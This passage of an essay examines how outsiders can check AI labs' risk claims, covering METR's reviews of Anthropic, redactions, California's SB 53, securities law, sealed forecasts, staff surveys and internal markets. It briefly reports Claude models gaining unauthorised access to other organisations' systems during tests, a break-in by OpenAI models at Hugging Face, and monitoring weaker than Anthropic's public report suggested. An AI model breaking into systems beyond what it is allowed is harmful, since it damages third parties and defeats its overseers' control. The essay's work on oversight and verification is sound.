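| Whistleblower protection | Officials and company managers | Some staff can safely report a danger | Usually the disclosure |
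| Securities filings | Investors and courts | A serious falsehood could be expensive | Whatever the company need not state |
| Government testing | Federal officials | Very little so far | The tests and their results |
| Sealed forecasts | Anyone | What someone forecast, and by what date | The reasons behind the forecast |
| Staff surveys | Whoever runs the survey | What a known share of staff say they believe | Who said what |
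| Internal markets | The company or an auditor | A combined forecast that people can score | The traders' evidence |

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. It said that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent much of the harm if misalignment did occur. The public version left out some material.

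*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's assessment in October. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but could not check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and METR kept all its conclusions.

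Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

This difference matters for forecasts because a risk that is low only because the models are weak could rise with the next model, while effective safeguards would give more reason to expect it to stay low. An outsider who learned only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know why the risk is low.

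The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. So private evidence can weaken a company's claim as well as support it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credited Anthropic with disclosing more than it had to, assuming it had not left out the worst. METR could test that assumption because it had access to withheld material that ordinary readers could not see.

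Suppose an outsider who has read the public report is 70% confident that the monitoring is good. Suppose also that reviewers who see the withheld material would express disappointment 15% of the time if the monitoring were good and 60% of the time if it were not. Their disappointment should lower the outsider's confidence to 37%. If they had expressed none, it should have risen to 83%. If the reviewers would have approved whatever they saw, their approval should leave the outsider's confidence at 70%.

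In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The case relied partly on a staff survey, and METR found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

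Preparing for a review can also turn up evidence that the company lacked. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how staff discovered in August, while assembling transcripts for METR, that the scan had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

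### More access and more redactions

METR's access to Anthropic increased in the autumn. Six METR staff could use Anthropic's internal systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). They had company hardware and desks, and Anthropic could not veto the publication of their risk analyses.

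Anthropic could redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

| METR's work in 2026 | Main evidence | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1, September | Information from Anthropic and a few tests of METR's own | Could review and edit it |
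| Misalignment review, October | The internal risk report | Could veto or redact it, but did neither |
| Research acceleration assessment, November | The internal risk report and extensive other private data | Could redact it, and removed most of the key evidence |

The reviewers learned more in November than in October, but could show readers less of the evidence for their conclusions. METR was allowed to disclose whether its findings depended on redacted material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are taking on trust. Even full publication might not have settled the matter, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

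Alongside the assessment, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. The second judgment is more useful for forecasting the pace of AI progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of a break-in by OpenAI's models at the AI company Hugging Face, thinks reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra (2026) accepts in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that outsiders generally have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argues that they should not also have to trust evaluators' judgment on hard scientific questions. Publishing the evidence would let outsiders form their own views and notice if an evaluator was too friendly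 to a lab. Cotra also argues that labs' current safety claims are too vague to verify, so investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence.

### Duties under California law

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, places its strictest duties on companies that train models with more than $10^{26}$ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they set, these companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using these models internally. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of certain incidents, such as a model evading its developer's control, that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

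These summaries give officials information about models that the public may not know exist. Outsiders cannot request the summaries, because the law exempts them from California's public records rules. The duty may not cover models trained with less computing power, which by Sam McCandlish's account include most of the Claude models released in 2026.

SB 53 helps the public more directly by banning materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Companies may redact trade secrets from the safety documents they have to publish. They must describe the redactions as far as they safely can and keep the full text for five years, so an investigator could later compare the two versions.

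The law also requires these companies to follow their own published safety frameworks, but lets them decide much of what the frameworks contain. Nathan Calvin, a critic quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), complained that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal use. Amodei defended the framework as necessary for flexibility. Mowshowitz also reports that a draft federal bill from Anthropic would have overridden much state law.

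SB 53's whistleblower provisions protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An employer may not prevent or punish a report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law's other rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

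These provisions do not cover talking to a journalist or reporting that a chief executive's forecast seems too optimistic. Outsiders may never hear about a disclosure to the attorney general, so a lack of public reports is little reassurance. Still, a company thinking of lying about its risks has to consider that its own safety staff may report it.

### Securities filings

When a lab sells shares to the public, investors can sue over false statements in its registration document and over misleading omissions from it. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets them sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that underwrote the sale. Directors and banks can avoid liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company cannot. Someone who bought at an offering price of $80 and sold at $60 before suing could recover up to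 $20 a share, minus any part of the fall that the defendants prove had another cause.

Forecasts are harder to challenge in court than statements of fact. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement merely because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can still mislead investors if it leaves out important facts about its basis. Suppose a lab's prospectus stated, "We believe AI will automate most of our research by 2028." The lab would not be liable just because this didn't happen by 2028, but it could be liable if its own researchers had told the board that 2035 was more likely and the prospectus left this out.

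The standard is looser after a company has listed. Investors who sue under the Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5 over a misleading statement in an interview or earnings call must show that the company knew it was false or was reckless. A 1995 law also protects many forward-looking statements if they come with meaningful warnings, though not those made in an initial public offering. Filings are therefore better for checking past figures, such as revenue, than for checking what insiders expect.

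### Government access before release

In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Officials could use this access to test some of a lab's claims. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes a licensing system in practice. The Commerce Department had used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models in June, and OpenAI had limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

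The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to disclose information about the framework. Outsiders can't infer much from a model's release without knowing what officials test or what would lead them to object. Publishing even a list of the models and tests, without the results, would make this government access more useful to outsiders.

### Sealed forecasts

Staff can also prove later what they expected without revealing it now. In 1676 the scientist Robert Hooke published the letters "ceiiinosssttuv" to claim an idea without giving it away. Two years later he rearranged them into the Latin for "as the extension, so the force", his law of springs.

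Lab staff could do this with a hash function, which turns any file into a short string called a fingerprint. With the common function SHA-256, the fingerprint has 64 characters. Changing one digit in the file changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody has publicly shown a way to make two different files with the same one. The lab would publish

$F = H(\text{forecasts},\, r)$

where $H$ is the hash function and $r$ is a long random string. When the questions resolve, the lab releases the forecasts and $r$, and anyone can recompute $F$ and score the forecasts. The random string prevents guessing. If a file contained only a whole-number percentage, an outsider could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possibilities and see which one matched.

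A matching fingerprint proves that the file existed when the lab published $F$ and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show who made the forecasts, what they had seen, or whether the lab sealed other files.

A sealed record can be worthless if the forecaster chooses which forecasts to open. Suppose an employee with no useful information says 90% on each of 40 questions, sealing each answer separately, and 20 of the events happen. The employee's real Brier score is 0.41. If the employee opens only the 20 successful forecasts, the score appears to be 0.01. A lab could also seal 1,024 files, one for each possible combination of answers to ten yes-or-no questions, and later open only the one that was completely right.

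To prevent this, an outside body could publish the questions first, accept one fingerprint covering each person's complete set of answers, and set the opening date. It could also score any unopened forecast as 1, the worst possible score. The employee who hid 20 failures would then score 0.505, so hiding them would make the record worse.

Some questions will resolve years before others, so a lab may not want to reveal all its forecasts at once. It can instead build a Merkle tree by fingerprinting each forecast separately, combining the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprinting each pair, and repeating until only one fingerprint is left. The lab publishes that final fingerprint. To prove that one forecast was among 1,024, it has to reveal only that forecast, its random string and ten other fingerprints.

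The questions should concern public outcomes, such as benchmark scores and release dates, so that superforecasters can answer them too. Years later, outsiders could compare the insiders' forecasts with those of the superforecasters, much as economists did with the Federal Reserve's forecasts.

### Surveys and markets inside labs

Volunteers who seal forecasts may not be typical of their colleagues. Buck and Anders would like a proper survey of how much inside information is worth. An outside organisation could ask a random sample of staff at several labs the same questions every three months, and publish the wording and response rates. It could also avoid the problems METR identified in Anthropic's survey, which had too small a sample, answer options that were too coarse, and poorly framed questions.

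Employees may fear that their employer will identify them. *Randomized Response* (Warner, 1965) introduced a way to protect people who answer sensitive questions. In a simple later version, each person privately tosses a coin, answers honestly after heads and says "yes" after tails whatever the truth. Suppose 200 employees answer whether their lab's public statements understate what its best model can do, and 60% say yes. About 50% would have said yes because of the coin, so the other 10 points come from the half who answered honestly, which suggests that 20% of staff think so. No individual "yes" reveals anyone's opinion, but the standard error is about 7 points, compared with about 3 if everyone had answered the question directly and honestly.

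An internal prediction market would collect forecasts continuously. *Corporate Prediction Markets* (Cowgill and Zitzewitz, 2015) studied markets at Google, Ford and an unnamed materials company. The markets forecast better than the companies' own experts, with a mean squared error up to 25% lower. Google's market was too optimistic, although biases generally shrank as traders gained experience.

An earlier study of Google's market, *Using Prediction Markets to Track Information Flows* (Cowgill, Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2009), found that employees who sat near one another traded in similar ways, and that traders were more optimistic after Google's share price rose. A lab's market could have the same problems, especially if most of its staff own shares.

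No frontier lab appears to publish prices from a market of this kind. Live prices could reveal a launch date, and staff could use them to bet on public markets. A lab could avoid both problems by sealing each day's prices and opening them after the question resolves. It would also have to exclude people who can decide the outcome, because a manager who had bet on a delay could cause one.

### Trade secrets, security and dependence

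Anthropic told METR that its November redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, particularly for anyone worried about how fast AI is advancing. But a lab can withhold evidence and still let readers know whether it matters to the conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which studied AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted. Commercial secrets also lose value over time, so a lab could agree to publish redacted evidence after a year or two. Some sharing is also desirable because, as Cotra observes, labs learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which often lack the detail needed to copy it.

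Outside reviewers also give attackers another target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March, then probed its systems in May and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data. It believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but considered both incidents near-misses. Keeping reviewers on company hardware, as Anthropic does, reduces the danger. Six more people add little to the risk of a leak from a company with thousands of employees. However, a reviewer who kept several labs' secrets in one place would be an unusually attractive target.

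Reviewers' dependence on the labs is harder to fix. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to lab employees, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts lab staff. METR also relies on labs for information. METR (2026) says its September evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 drew mainly on material from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview.

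Labs may also use their models differently from how they present them to reviewers. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI told reporters that labs' published tests may not have been representative of actual use, and that models inside the labs sometimes run without safeguards (Gioino, 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). Reviewers can ask for specific written assurances, because a company would find it harder to excuse a false answer to a precise question than a vague public claim. When METR evaluated GPT-5, OpenAI's answers to a checklist made METR more confident that the test results were not misleading, according to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

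METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic publicly is some evidence that Anthropic has not captured it. Anthropic also requires that its evaluators hold no equity in the company, and it has brought in other evaluators, including SecureBio and Accenture, so a lenient review by one could stand out from the rest. But an evaluator that expects to need access again still has a reason to be lenient. Amodei has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but those supervisors have legal powers that a bank cannot take away. Unless a law gives AI evaluators similar powers, outsiders should treat a lab's unexplained decision to end a review as a bad sign, because a lab with reassuring evidence would usually want someone to confirm it.
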